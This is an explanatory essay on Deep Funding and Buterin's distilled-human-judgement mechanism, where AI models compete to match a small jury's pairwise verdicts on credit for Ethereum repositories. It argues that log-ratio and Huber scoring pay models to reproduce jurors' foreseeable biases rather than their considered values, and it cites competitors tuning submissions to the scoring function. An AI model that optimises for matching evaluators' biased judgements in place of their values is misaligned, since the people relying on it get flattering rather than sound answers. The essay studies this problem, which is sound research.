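# Do AI models rewarded for matching human jurors learn the jurors' biases instead of their values?

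## How a few human verdicts settle a contest between AI models

Distilled human judgement is a mechanism for answering a long list of questions when people have time to answer only a few of them. Anyone may submit a complete set of answers, usually with the help of an AI model. A human jury answers a small sample of the questions, and the submissions that agree best with the jury supply the answers to the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described the mechanism in his February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*.

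The idea grew out of betting markets. Buterin (2024), in *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*, credits the economist Robin Hanson with an early form of it. Suppose a community trusts some procedure for reaching decisions, but the procedure is slow and expensive. For every decision, the community opens a small market in which people bet on what the procedure would conclude. It then runs the procedure in perhaps 0.01% of cases and settles those bets by the result. In all other cases, it uses the market price in place of the procedure. Buterin calls this a distilled version of the procedure, by analogy with machine learning, where engineers distil a large model by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. He argues that AI makes such small markets practical, because a model can study a question at almost no cost, while no skilled trader will do so with only ten dollars at stake.

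### From the list of questions to the final answer

The organisers first write the list of questions, which may run to thousands. They then recruit a jury and ask it a small number of them; Buterin's figure is about a hundred. Meanwhile they open the contest to any person, AI model or person working with a model. Each competitor must answer the whole list.

A post by the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, compares the arrangement to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but grades only 100. Many models grade all 1,000. The model that best matches the teacher's 100 grades wins, and its grades are used for everyone. Competitors do not know which questions the jury has answered, so they have to try to do well on all of them. The arrangement depends on that secrecy, so the organisers hide at least some of the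 jury's answers until submissions close and base the final score on those.

Buterin's scheme can in principle handle any sort of question, but its main use so far has been to divide credit, and money along with it, among many items. Each item receives a weight, its share of the total credit, and the weights in one list sum to 1. A juror would struggle to say whether a given item deserves 2% or 3% of the credit, because the answer depends on every other item in the list. The organisers therefore ask for pairwise comparisons, in which a juror says which of two items deserves more credit and how many times more (the multiplier). *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), a study of 611 such comparisons, explains that this format lets a juror concentrate on one pair at a time and leaves others to assemble the full set of weights.

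### Scoring two submissions by hand

Competitors submit weights and jurors give ratios, so the organisers need a way to compare the two. Buterin's essay gives this formula, summed over all the jury's comparisons:

score = Σ (log x_B − log x_A − log r)²

Here x_A and x_B are the weights that a submission gives to items A and B, and r is how many times as much credit the juror thinks B deserves as A. If the juror prefers A, r is below 1. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means the submission reproduced every ratio exactly. Because the formula uses logarithms, an error by a factor of two adds the same amount to the score whether the submission's ratio is too high or too low, and whether the juror said 2 or 200.

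In a simple example, a jury gives three verdicts on three items: B deserves twice as much as A, C deserves twice as much as B, and C deserves 8 times as much as A. One competitor submits weights for A, B and C in the proportions 1 : 2 : 4, or 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. Another submits a steeper list, 1 : 4 : 16, or 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76. With base-2 logarithms, missing a verdict by a factor of 2 adds exactly one point.

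| Comparison | Jury's ratio | First submission's ratio | Squared error | Second submission's ratio | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C to B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C to A | 8 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **1** | | **3** |

The first submission wins, but its error isn't zero, and no submission's could be. If B deserves twice as much as A, and C twice as much as B, then C deserves four times as much as A, but the jury said eight. No list of weights can exactly match verdicts that are inconsistent in this way, as human verdicts usually are, so even the best possible entry has some error.

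The organisers could adopt the winner's weights, or they could look for the mixture of submissions that best fits the jury's verdicts. One way to mix submissions is to average the logarithms of their ratios. In the example, the best mixture is two parts of the first submission to one part of the second. It puts B at about 2.5 times A and C at about 2.5 times B, which gives A, B and C weights of roughly 0.10, 0.26 and 0.64. This mixture scores one third of a point, which is better than either submission alone and the best that any list of weights can do with these three verdicts.

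Each submission's reward can then be proportional to its share of the mixture. *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* solicits entries for a contest in which a submission that makes up 30% of the mixture earns 30% of a $30,000 prize pool. Under this rule, the first competitor above would receive $20,000 and the second $10,000. The second fits three times worse but still earns a third of the money because it improves the mixture, which an exact copy of the first would not do. Its list is too steep where the first is too flat, so their errors partly cancel.

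Squaring gives extreme verdicts great influence. If a juror says 999 and a submission implies 4, that comparison adds about 63 points to the penalty, as much as 63 misses by a factor of two. The organisers changed the rule for the 2026 contest. Competitors writing in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describe a Huber loss on the same log-ratios, which squares small errors but makes the penalty for large ones grow only linearly. If the switch comes at a factor of two, the 999 verdict counts as much as about 15 misses of that size.

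Competitors can also trade instead of submitting a list. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose a market with one token per item, where each token pays out the weight that jurors give its item. A trader who sees a token priced at 0.03 and expects jurors to say 0.05 buys it, which pushes the price up. Because the weights must sum to 1, anyone can exchange one unit of currency for a full set of tokens, which keeps the prices consistent with one another. In some of the markets, bets count only if the jury evaluates the item. Traders do not know in advance which items the jury will choose, so they have reason to price each one as though the jury were about to judge it. The closing prices become the weights. Competitors can stay out of markets they know nothing about, and entering many models in the hope that one gets lucky is no longer profitable, because each model needs its own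 stake. Yeung and colleagues also argue that the market filters out some of the jurors' errors.

### Deep Funding

Deep Funding put the mechanism into practice in 2025 and 2026. Ethereum runs on open-source software held in public repositories, and most repositories rely on others, called dependencies. Competitors had to estimate how much credit each repository deserves. Jurors were asked "Has A or B been more valuable to Ethereum's success?", according to Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*. They knew the Ethereum ecosystem and joined by nomination, invitation or application. The project set aside $170,000 for the repositories and $50,000 for winning models and shared research. The organisers chose the winning model of the 2025 trial using 629 comparisons from about 40 jurors. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, a donation page, uses that model's percentages to split incoming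 money among 45 repositories. A second round had $350,000 to distribute among 98 repositories and used market prices instead of a single winning model. Its operators give an example in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. If go-ethereum, the most prominent program for running an Ethereum node, ends with a weight of 0.1, it is due $35,000. If jurors also attribute 80% of its value to its own work, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to its dependencies.

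The organisers' documents give different totals for the trial jury's comparisons, ranging from 628 to about 700. In a reply below *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a commenter who appears to speak for the organisers explains that they used 407 of the comparisons for training and for a public ranking, and kept others hidden to decide the final order. Competitors could therefore study several hundred of the jury's verdicts before predicting the rest.

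The jury covered the major projects much more thoroughly than their dependencies. Of the 611 votes in *deepfunding jury analysis*, 402 concerned 35 major projects, which make only 595 possible pairs, so coverage at that level was fairly dense. The other 209 votes covered only 144 of the roughly 5,000 dependencies. For the rest, a model's answer would stand without any juror having looked at the item, so this is where the mechanism relies most on the winning models having learned something that carries over to items the jurors didn't judge.

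### What a verdict contains besides judgement

A verdict here is one juror's recorded answer to one question, on one occasion and in one wording. Allan Niemerg, who built the voting app for the second round, describes one in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. During the trial, a juror rated Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, 999 times more valuable than Remix, an editor for writing them. After the organisers reconciled that answer with all the others, Solidity's share was roughly a quarter of the funding.

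Niemerg points out that nobody could tell whether the juror wanted that, since the app never showed the consequences of an answer. A considered verdict is the answer a juror would endorse given full information, enough time, and exposure to the best opposing arguments. After seeing the quarter share and hearing the case for Remix, this juror might have stood by 999 or settled on 20. The only information about the juror in the scoring formula is r, the recorded ratio, so a considered answer of 20 would not affect the score.

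A verdict can differ from the considered one in several ways, and asking more people corrects some of them better than others. Shared bias is an error that most jurors make in the same direction. Exaggeration may be an example. The median multiplier in the trial was 5, but the median ratio between projects was only 1.8 in the set of weights that best reconciled all the comparisons. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three, which is probably too high, because disagreement between jurors also shrinks the fitted ratios. If one juror puts A at five times B and another puts B at five times A, the fitted ratio is 1, even if neither juror habitually exaggerates. Jurors in the trial disagreed about which project should rank higher 40% of the time, so disagreement must have shrunk the ratios considerably. Some shared exaggeration may well remain after allowing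 for this, but we can't tell how much from these two medians.

Juror-specific bias is a lasting tendency of one juror that the others do not have. Someone who writes compilers for a living might favour compilers in every comparison. Noise is the part of a verdict that would not recur if the same juror faced the question again. A juror might answer 5 on Monday and 3 on Friday, having learned nothing in between. The 999 could be either. If the juror gives enormous numbers whenever the preference is clear, it is juror-specific bias, but if the juror would have answered 50 when asked again, most of it was noise.

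Yeung and colleagues write the expected jury estimate of a weight as the true weight plus an expected bias, and they warn that with so few jurors the estimate will also vary widely around that value. A bigger jury reduces the variation and dilutes juror-specific biases, provided that the new jurors don't all come from the same part of the field. It does not reduce a bias that all the jurors share. If every juror doubles a ratio that ought to be 2, a hundred jurors will still average 4, and their estimate will look more certain than one from ten jurors.

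Agreement between jurors is weaker evidence than it looks, because two jurors who share a bias will also agree. For pairs of projects that received exactly two votes, *deepfunding jury analysis* found that both votes went to the same project 63% of the time for the major projects and 89% of the time for dependencies. The first figure rests on only 60 pairs, so the true rate could lie anywhere from about 51% to 75%, and coin-tossing would produce 50%. The second is much higher, plausibly because the dependencies differ more from one another, which makes more of the comparisons easy. When jurors disagree, the cause may be noise or a personal bias, but they may also differ about what Ethereum is for in a way that no amount of reflection would resolve, in which case neither has made an error.

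*distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* promotes the mechanism as a practical form of AI alignment. It describes hypothetical companies in which competing models make decisions about budgets and promotions, and only the models that best match executives' own choices have influence. This would be alignment if matching people's verdicts amounted to sharing their values. A model can improve its score by working out why jurors value what they value, or by noticing that they exaggerate or favour names they recognise, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these. Do models that win by agreeing with a jury learn what the jurors would endorse on reflection, or only their biases, their reactions to the wording, and their noise?

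## Choosing the target: the verdict given or the verdict on reflection

Nobody can tell whether a model has learned the jurors' biases without deciding what an unbiased answer would be. Deep Funding left this open. David Gasquez, who competed in it, writes in his notes on the project that competitors earn rewards for getting close to the "jurors' ground truth", but he also lists open problems, including what the metric should be and how anyone would judge the final weights.

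### Three answers to one question

Suppose a contest asks jurors how to divide credit between a popular wallet, a program for holding and sending money, and a little-known cryptography library. One juror says the wallet deserves 8 times as much as the library. If the organisers asked several hundred qualified people and averaged the logarithms of their ratios, the wallet would get 2 times as much. Suppose the juror then learns that the wallet, like most of its rivals, uses the library to sign every transaction. She also hears the best argument for the wallet, that it brought many people to Ethereum, and has an afternoon to think. She decides that the library deserves twice as much as the wallet, a ratio of ½.

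An organiser could defend any of these numbers as the correct answer, but the choice greatly affects the scores. If the target is the recorded verdict of 8, a submission of ½ is off by four doublings and gets a penalty of 16 points under the squared formula, while a submission of 8 gets none. If the target is the considered verdict, the submission of 8 gets the 16-point penalty and the submission of ½ gets none.

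The case for the verdict as given is that there may be nothing else to measure. Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, holds that there is no objective truth about the share each project deserves, and he proposes to judge a set of weights by how closely it matches the jurors' own comparisons. Anyone can check such a score, and no organiser can overrule a juror by declaring her confused. But the jurors don't seem to treat their recorded answers as final. Gasquez reports that in the pilot the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals received 30% of the weight, and that jurors found weights on this scale unreasonable. They may have been objecting to the formula that combined the verdicts, since the choice of formula changes the weights a great deal. Either way, they were judging the result by some standard that was missing from their recorded verdicts.

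The average of a large jury is the natural target when a vote is meant to decide. Gasquez's examples are a local referendum, with hundreds of voters and two options, and the Hugo Awards for science fiction, with thousands of ballots and about five finalists. A vote counts even if the voter misread the leaflet. An organiser who wants a jury to have this authority can treat a small jury as a sample of a large one and recruit more jurors to see how far off the sample was. In the example, averaging lowered the wallet's figure from 8 to 2, but the 2 may still reflect something most of the several hundred jurors have in common, such as having heard of the wallet and not of the library.

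Deep Funding asked its jurors which project had been more valuable to Ethereum's success, rather than asking them to vote on who should get the money. A juror can get that question wrong by her own standards. If the organisers want the jury's answer as evidence about value rather than as a binding decision, they have a reason to prefer the considered verdict, but they then have to explain what "considered" means.

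### What reflection is supposed to add

Philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person by asking what that person would want under better conditions. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, proposes that a person's good is roughly what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he was doing. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus has different needs (he needs no more information, for example), so Railton asks what he would want to want if he were about to step into Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear fluids.

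Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, states in general terms that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value if the conditions for valuing were ideal. He lists the questions this leaves open, two of which the organiser of a contest has to answer: which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. In Deep Funding, "we" might be the jurors, everyone who builds on Ethereum, or everyone who uses it.

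John Rawls's method, reflective equilibrium, is a procedure, not an idealised person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from judgements that people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. The last condition would exclude a juror who maintains one of the two projects. The person then looks for general principles that would account for these judgements, and adjusts both judgements and principles until they agree. In the narrow version, she only makes her existing views more orderly. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them, and may change her mind completely. The juror who said 8 might also believe that software deserves more credit than anything built on it. Once she notices that these conflict, she has to give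 up one or the other, and she can notice this without learning any new facts about wallets.

None of these accounts guarantees a single answer. Rawls accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on where she starts and how her reflection proceeds. Railton thinks we can often say how learning one fact would change a desire. He thinks we might extend this fact by fact to full information if the order of the facts makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". He also warns that giving people the information may change what we hoped to measure. For example, a juror who spends a week studying a cryptography library to judge it fairly may become enthusiastic about cryptography libraries in the process.

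Reflection may not remove the errors that most need removing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that professional philosophers' judgements shifted with the order and framing of the cases, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic made the shifts smaller. Defenders of Rawls's method answer that a person who knows about framing effects can allow for them. That seems right, but organisers would then have to show each juror how the framing had moved her own answers, as well as telling her to think hard.

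Another question is why an actual person should defer to her better-informed self. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either has trouble giving those informed wishes any authority over the person or becomes circular. An organiser has an easier task than Railton did, because jurors can agree beforehand that their answers under certain conditions will override their first ones.

### Preferences that the question creates

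All this supposes that the juror has a view for reflection to uncover. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews two decades of experiments suggesting that people often have no such view and put together a preference when somebody asks for one. The best known of them took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets such as this:

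| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one set a higher price on the long shot.

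The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed thirteen explanations that would have made it harmless to economics, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed new experiments to rule these out. The reversals persisted. Slovic's explanation is that because a price is an amount of money, being asked for one draws attention to the amounts of money in the bet, whereas making a choice draws attention to the odds. He adds that the choice has no better claim than the price to be the "true" preference.

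The effect also appears outside gambling. When Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the costlier programme. Deep Funding's jurors had to choose and supply a number in the same verdict, so their choice and their number may well rest on different considerations.

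If this is how jurors work, the facts, the arguments and the free afternoon helped to create the considered verdict of ½ in the wallet example, rather than revealing one the juror already held. Slovic quotes a remark he had made with two colleagues, to the effect that someone who designs a survey on the value of the environment is an architect, not an archaeologist. An organiser who chose other facts and arguments might have led the juror to a different verdict.

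I think the objection is correct about many verdicts and wrong about others, and experiments can help to sort them.

Market experiments eventually eliminated the gamblers' reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but such treatment may create a preference as easily as it reveals one. A gentler test is to show people the conflict and let them decide what to do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, had them choose between lotteries, and pointed out where the choices broke the rules. Many participants revised their choices to fit. Others may stand by theirs, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) discusses the possibility that people break such rules deliberately and consider this rational. Choices that people defend after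 seeing the conflict are better evidence of what they value than choices they drop at once, which were probably slips.

Rewording or repeating a question gives a similar test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined ratings of the kind that developers use to train language models. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and reflection seems unlikely to uncover her real opinion of it. But when people rated the harmfulness of two requests that meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Three pairs of requests are too few to show how often people's answers are stable in general, but the results do show that stable and unstable answers can occur in the same data, and that asking again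 can help to tell them apart.

However, a juror's verdicts can be stable and still reflect a misreading or a bias. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency. A juror who always favours the better-known project will pass them too.

### Why verdicts alone cannot separate values from bias

It would be convenient if a clever enough model could study that juror's verdicts, work out that she has a weakness for famous names, and subtract it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not contain the information this would take. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents her values, and a planner p, which represents her way of turning values into actions, including all her biases.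 Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

They then assume the observer knows π perfectly. Even so, for any values R, some planner turns R into exactly the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore R and simply output π. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any values.

In the wallet example, suppose that the wallet is 16 times better known than the library. At least four accounts of the juror fit her verdict:

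| What she values | How she reaches a verdict | Wallet to library |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to other software, by which the library deserves twice as much | Inflates the wallet's share 16 times because she knows its name | 8 |
| Usefulness and public reach, by which the wallet deserves 8 times as much | Reports her values accurately | 8 |
| Nothing about either project | Follows a fixed habit | 8 |
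| Obscurity, by which the library deserves 8 times as much | Reports the opposite of her values | 8 |

If the money followed her values, the library would receive two thirds of the pair's credit on the first account and one ninth on the second. No quantity of similar verdicts would settle which is right. To see why, write u for the logarithm of what she thinks a project is worth, f for the logarithm of its fame, and b for the strength of her bias. Her verdict on the wallet (W) and the library (L), also as a logarithm, is

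v = (u_W − u_L) + b(f_W − f_L)

If we add c·f to the worth of every project and reduce the bias from b to b − c, every verdict stays the same, whatever the value of c. When c = 0, fame is entirely a bias. When c = b, it is entirely something she values, and in between it is partly each. A competitor can therefore fit her verdicts perfectly and predict the next thousand without identifying c.

Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair of values and planner that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of the behaviour. The odd accounts in the table contain little more than that description: a habit with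 no values behind it, or values defined as doing whatever she does. They are therefore among the simplest available. Reversing both the values and the planner takes only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite either. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

The account most of us would call reasonable is probably longer than these, because it has to specify the biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that the reasonable account is longer but don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, choosing the simplest account would not reliably pick out the reasonable one, because the reversed account is always about as short.

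An assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observing behaviour cannot supply them. People plainly share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. For a jury, one might be that the number of people a project serves may be a reason to give it credit, but its name is not. Another is that an answer given after seeing the evidence counts for more than one given before. Researchers who study how people revise their choices rely on a similar assumption. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) confronted participants with their inconsistent choices about retirement investments and let them change their answers. A University of Michigan notice of a talk on the study explicitly states the assumption that the revised choices reflect people's preferences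 more closely than the originals.

Recent work on training AI systems has found the same limit. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a person who repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, while an AI system sees only her picks. Suppose she mistakes half of all failures for successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time will seem to her to succeed 70% of the time, so she will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option does succeed 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that for fixed biases of this kind, the AI system can do no better than guess, however long it watches.

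The observer can do better by intervening, but the intervention has to change whatever the bias depends on. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives it up, while someone with a strong enough confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The same intervention doesn't reveal the bias of a person who only overlooks some successes, because she sees the forced failures as clearly as anyone.

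For the juror who favours famous projects, another six hundred comparisons with the names on display would therefore improve the estimate of what she says but not show why she says it. The organisers could instead withhold the names and tell her how many users each project has. If her answer stays near 8, she may really value reach. If it drops to ½, the name was probably responsible. Hiding the names without giving the numbers would be a worse test, since a juror who values reach would have no way to judge it. Even the better test shows only that the name influenced her, and the organisers still have to assume that it shouldn't have.

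Correcting the verdicts by machine still requires a normative assumption, because someone has to decide on the jurors' behalf what the detector should count as a bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that adjusting for biases detected in human feedback improves what a model learns from it, even when the detection is imperfect. The paper also acknowledges that letting a language model determine the truth against people's explicit feedback risks being paternalistic.

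### A definition that organisers can use

No juror can have full information and unlimited time, so a contest needs a version of the considered verdict that it can obtain. One workable version could use a named panel whose members have nothing to gain from the result. Each member reads the same file of facts about both items and the strongest case for each, taking as long as she likes. She then sees how she answered the same question in other wordings and how her answer would affect the funding. The target is the geometric mean of the ratios that the members still stand by.

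Every part of this definition is a normative assumption, including the choice of facts for the file, so the organisers should publish it before the contest opens and let jurors and competitors object. They can collect reflective verdicts for perhaps a few dozen questions, by having jurors deliberate or reconsider their earlier answers. The quick verdicts are still evidence about the target, and comparing them with the reflective verdicts shows how reliable that evidence is.

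If panel members still disagree at the end, the organisers should publish the spread along with the average, because people who have heard the same facts and arguments may value different things. If one member's answer keeps moving between 1 and 4 as the wording changes, she has given no grounds for preferring 2 to 3, so the organisers should record the whole range and penalise only submissions outside it.

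## What the scoring rule pays models to predict

If organisers score submissions against quick verdicts, competitors earn money by predicting those verdicts, even if the organisers have published a careful definition of the considered verdict. The best prediction depends on the scoring rule, and for the rules in Deep Funding it can be calculated exactly.

### Why the competitor who is right loses

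For one pair of items, let t be the logarithm of the ratio that jurors would endorse on reflection, and v the logarithm of the ratio that one juror actually gives. Then

v = t + b + e

Here b is the shared bias, and e is everything that varies around it with an average of zero, such as noise and the quirks of individual jurors. A competitor reports x and receives a penalty of (x − v)². On average, this comes to

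expected penalty = (x − t − b)² + variance of e

The competitor can't affect the variance. The other term is zero when the report x equals t + b, so the best report is the expected verdict, including the bias b. If a competitor instead reports t, the right answer, their expected penalty is higher by b² on every comparison.

Suppose one item deserves twice as much credit as another, but jurors predictably say it deserves four times as much. In natural logarithms, which the 2025 contest used, the bias is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2. A competitor who reports 2 loses (ln 2)², or about 0.48, on each comparison, and one who reports 4 loses nothing.

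The first competitor still does worse on average when jurors are less predictable. If a third of verdicts are 2, a third are 4 and a third are 8, she does better than her rival on the 2s and worse on the 4s and 8s. She could come out ahead by luck over three or four comparisons, but over a hundred independent ones she should expect to finish 48 points behind, about six times the standard deviation of the gap.

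Competitors submit a list of weights, so the winning list can reflect a bias only if weights can express it. A list can favour famous projects by giving each of them a higher weight. It can also reproduce exaggeration. If jurors square every ratio, the best-fitting weights change from 1:2:4 to 1:4:16. But weights can't express a habit of favouring whichever project appears on the left of the screen, because they don't depend on screen position. If the organisers shuffle the positions, that habit only adds error to everyone's score.

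Some competitors openly optimised for the scoring rule. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one notes that his model's objective function is identical to the contest's scoring function. In the 2026 contest, a competitor scored each project by hand and converted the scores into weights with a formula whose temperature setting controls how much a higher score raises a project's weight. At a temperature of 35, a project 8 points ahead of another gets about 1.3 times its weight, and at a temperature of 4 it gets 7.4 times. According to the write-up in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, every step down from 35 to 4 improved the result, until Solidity alone had about 37% of the weight. The competitor concluded that the jury has strong opinions about relative importance. That may be true, but more unequal weights would also have scored better if the jurors' opinions were moderate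 and their multipliers inflated.

### What each rule does with a lopsided jury

Forecasters should report the mean of what they expect if they want to minimise squared error, and the median if they want to minimise absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly a contest can go wrong when forecasters and judges have different rules in mind. He simulated a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always reported the true mean. Another always reported 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the first forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 compared with 7.61. Her absolute error was slightly higher, 0.97 compared with 0.96, because the value was far below its mean on most days.

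Jury verdicts can be lopsided in the same way. The table shows the best single report for two juries of five, with errors measured on a log scale. The middle column uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a factor of two and linearly beyond that. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) calls the best report under this rule the Huber mean and describes it as an intermediary between the median and the mean.

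| Jury's verdicts | Squared error | Huber loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 64 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, ½ | 4.6 | 6.7 | 8 |

With the first jury, one extreme juror doubles the answer under squared error, while under absolute error it doesn't matter how extreme that juror is. If the 64 is a careless exaggeration, absolute error is clearly better. But the second jury could be judging the wallet and the cryptography library from the earlier example, with four jurors who know only the wallet's name and one who knows that the wallet depends on the library. Absolute error would then discard the only informed verdict. A rule that limits the effect of outliers does so whether the outlying juror is careless or knows something the others don't, and it doesn't correct an error that most of the jury makes.

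One extreme juror had a large effect on the weights in the 2025 trial. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez removed each juror from the training data in turn and recalculated the weights. Removing the extreme juror, who had supplied 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the weights by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by 5%.

The choice of rule also changed what competitors were trying to predict. Yeung and colleagues explain that during the trial, the organisers scored the modelling contest by squared error on logarithms but used the Huber loss to turn the same jury's comparisons into payouts for the betting market. A competitor who entered both therefore had reason to submit different numbers to each. In 2026, the part of the contest on each project's dependencies used absolute error. Gneiting recommends announcing either the scoring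 rule or the quantity wanted, such as a mean or a median, and *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) recommends the same for forecasts of war. Competitors then know which summary of the verdicts to predict, but they are still predicting the verdicts.

### Would hiding the jurors remove their bias?

Yeung and colleagues argue that a market can do better than this. They write the expected payout of an item's token as w + b, where w is the item's true weight and b is the jury's expected bias, both measured as shares of the total credit, not logarithms. A trader who knew both numbers would buy below w + b and sell above it, so the price would settle at w + b and the funding would reflect the jury's bias.

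Yeung and colleagues propose keeping the jurors' bias from the traders. The organisers could select the jurors after trading ends, or hide who they are until then. Yeung and colleagues say traders who don't know the bias would buy and sell until the price reached w, and they call the market a "denoisifier" of the jurors' scores. In practice, no trader knows w exactly either, so the price would be an estimate of it.

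This would be a considerable achievement, since the price would then be more accurate than the jury that decides the payout. To see whether it works, consider what a trader should pay for a token if she knows nothing about the individual jurors. Leaving aside fees and her attitude to risk, she should pay up to the payout she expects given everything she knows:

expected payout = expected w + expected b

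The price will therefore equal the traders' best estimate of w only if the expected bias, given everything they know, is zero. Not knowing the jurors' bias isn't enough, because a trader who has never met the jurors can still expect them to favour projects they have heard of, and she will pay more for those projects' tokens.

Yeung and colleagues are right about biases that traders can't foresee, such as that of the compiler writer who always favours compilers. If traders don't know that this person is on the jury, and someone with the opposite leaning was just as likely to be chosen, they have no reason to raise the price of compilers. The bias will then affect the verdicts without affecting the prices. But if everyone knows that the organisers recruit mostly from people who write compilers, traders can foresee the bias without knowing who the jurors are.

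The condition has to hold for each item separately. The true weights and the jury's weights each sum to 1, so the biases across a whole list always sum to zero, even if jurors' bias toward famous projects has moved half the money to the wrong ones.

In the earlier example, the first item deserves twice as much as the second. Suppose now that, as far as competitors can tell, the jury is equally likely to say 2 or 4. They can then foresee half of the original bias on the logarithmic scale. A competitor who reports 2 loses either nothing or 0.48, for an average of 0.24. One who reports 2.83, halfway between 2 and 4 on that scale, loses 0.12 either way. In the top row of the table, the jury is equally likely to say 1 or 4, so competitors can't tell which way it will err.

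| Bias that competitors can foresee | Best report | First item's share of the credit | Extra expected penalty for reporting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 67% | 0 |
| Half | 2.83 | 74% | 0.12 |
| All | 4 | 80% | 0.48 |

A market gives nearly the same result. The first item's token would trade at about 73 cents, and a trader who sold it at 67 cents because that is its true value would expect to lose 6 or 7 cents per token. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, halving the foreseeable bias cuts the reward for including it to a quarter. Partial secrecy therefore weakens the incentive to include the bias, but it doesn't bring the price down to w.

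Competitors can predict several of the most likely biases for any jury. They can look up how famous a project is, and they can expect anchoring if they know which number the jurors will see before answering. They can also expect jurors to inflate their multipliers, as those in the trial probably did.

Competitors in Deep Funding could use published information about the contest as well as general psychology. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes one competitor in the 2026 contest who compared a first model with the published verdicts from the trial before building a second. Another started from the public seed weights and trained a model to predict only how far the jury would depart from them. The jurors' identities mattered less because a committee decided which of their judgments would count. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* names the committee's three members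 and explains that they choose comparisons with strong written rationales. A competitor could reasonably guess that this favours projects whose value is easy to explain.

Models may be able to learn even individual jurors' quirks if the same people serve again. The trial's training data labelled each verdict with a juror code, and the median juror made 12 of the comparisons. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) found that a language model predicts an evaluator's judgments better after seeing examples from that person than from someone else, with the largest advantage at four to eight examples. Those examples may reveal the person's values as well as their biases. A Deep Funding competitor submits one list for the whole jury, so knowing each juror's habits helps only to the extent that it reveals the average habit, or which juror will judge which pair.

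The trial market's results can't show whether prices were close to w. Of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers welcome this as a sign that people can earn money by judging accurately. But the tokens paid out according to the jurors' decisions, so a trader who had foreseen the jurors' bias would have made at least as much as one who knew the projects' true worth.

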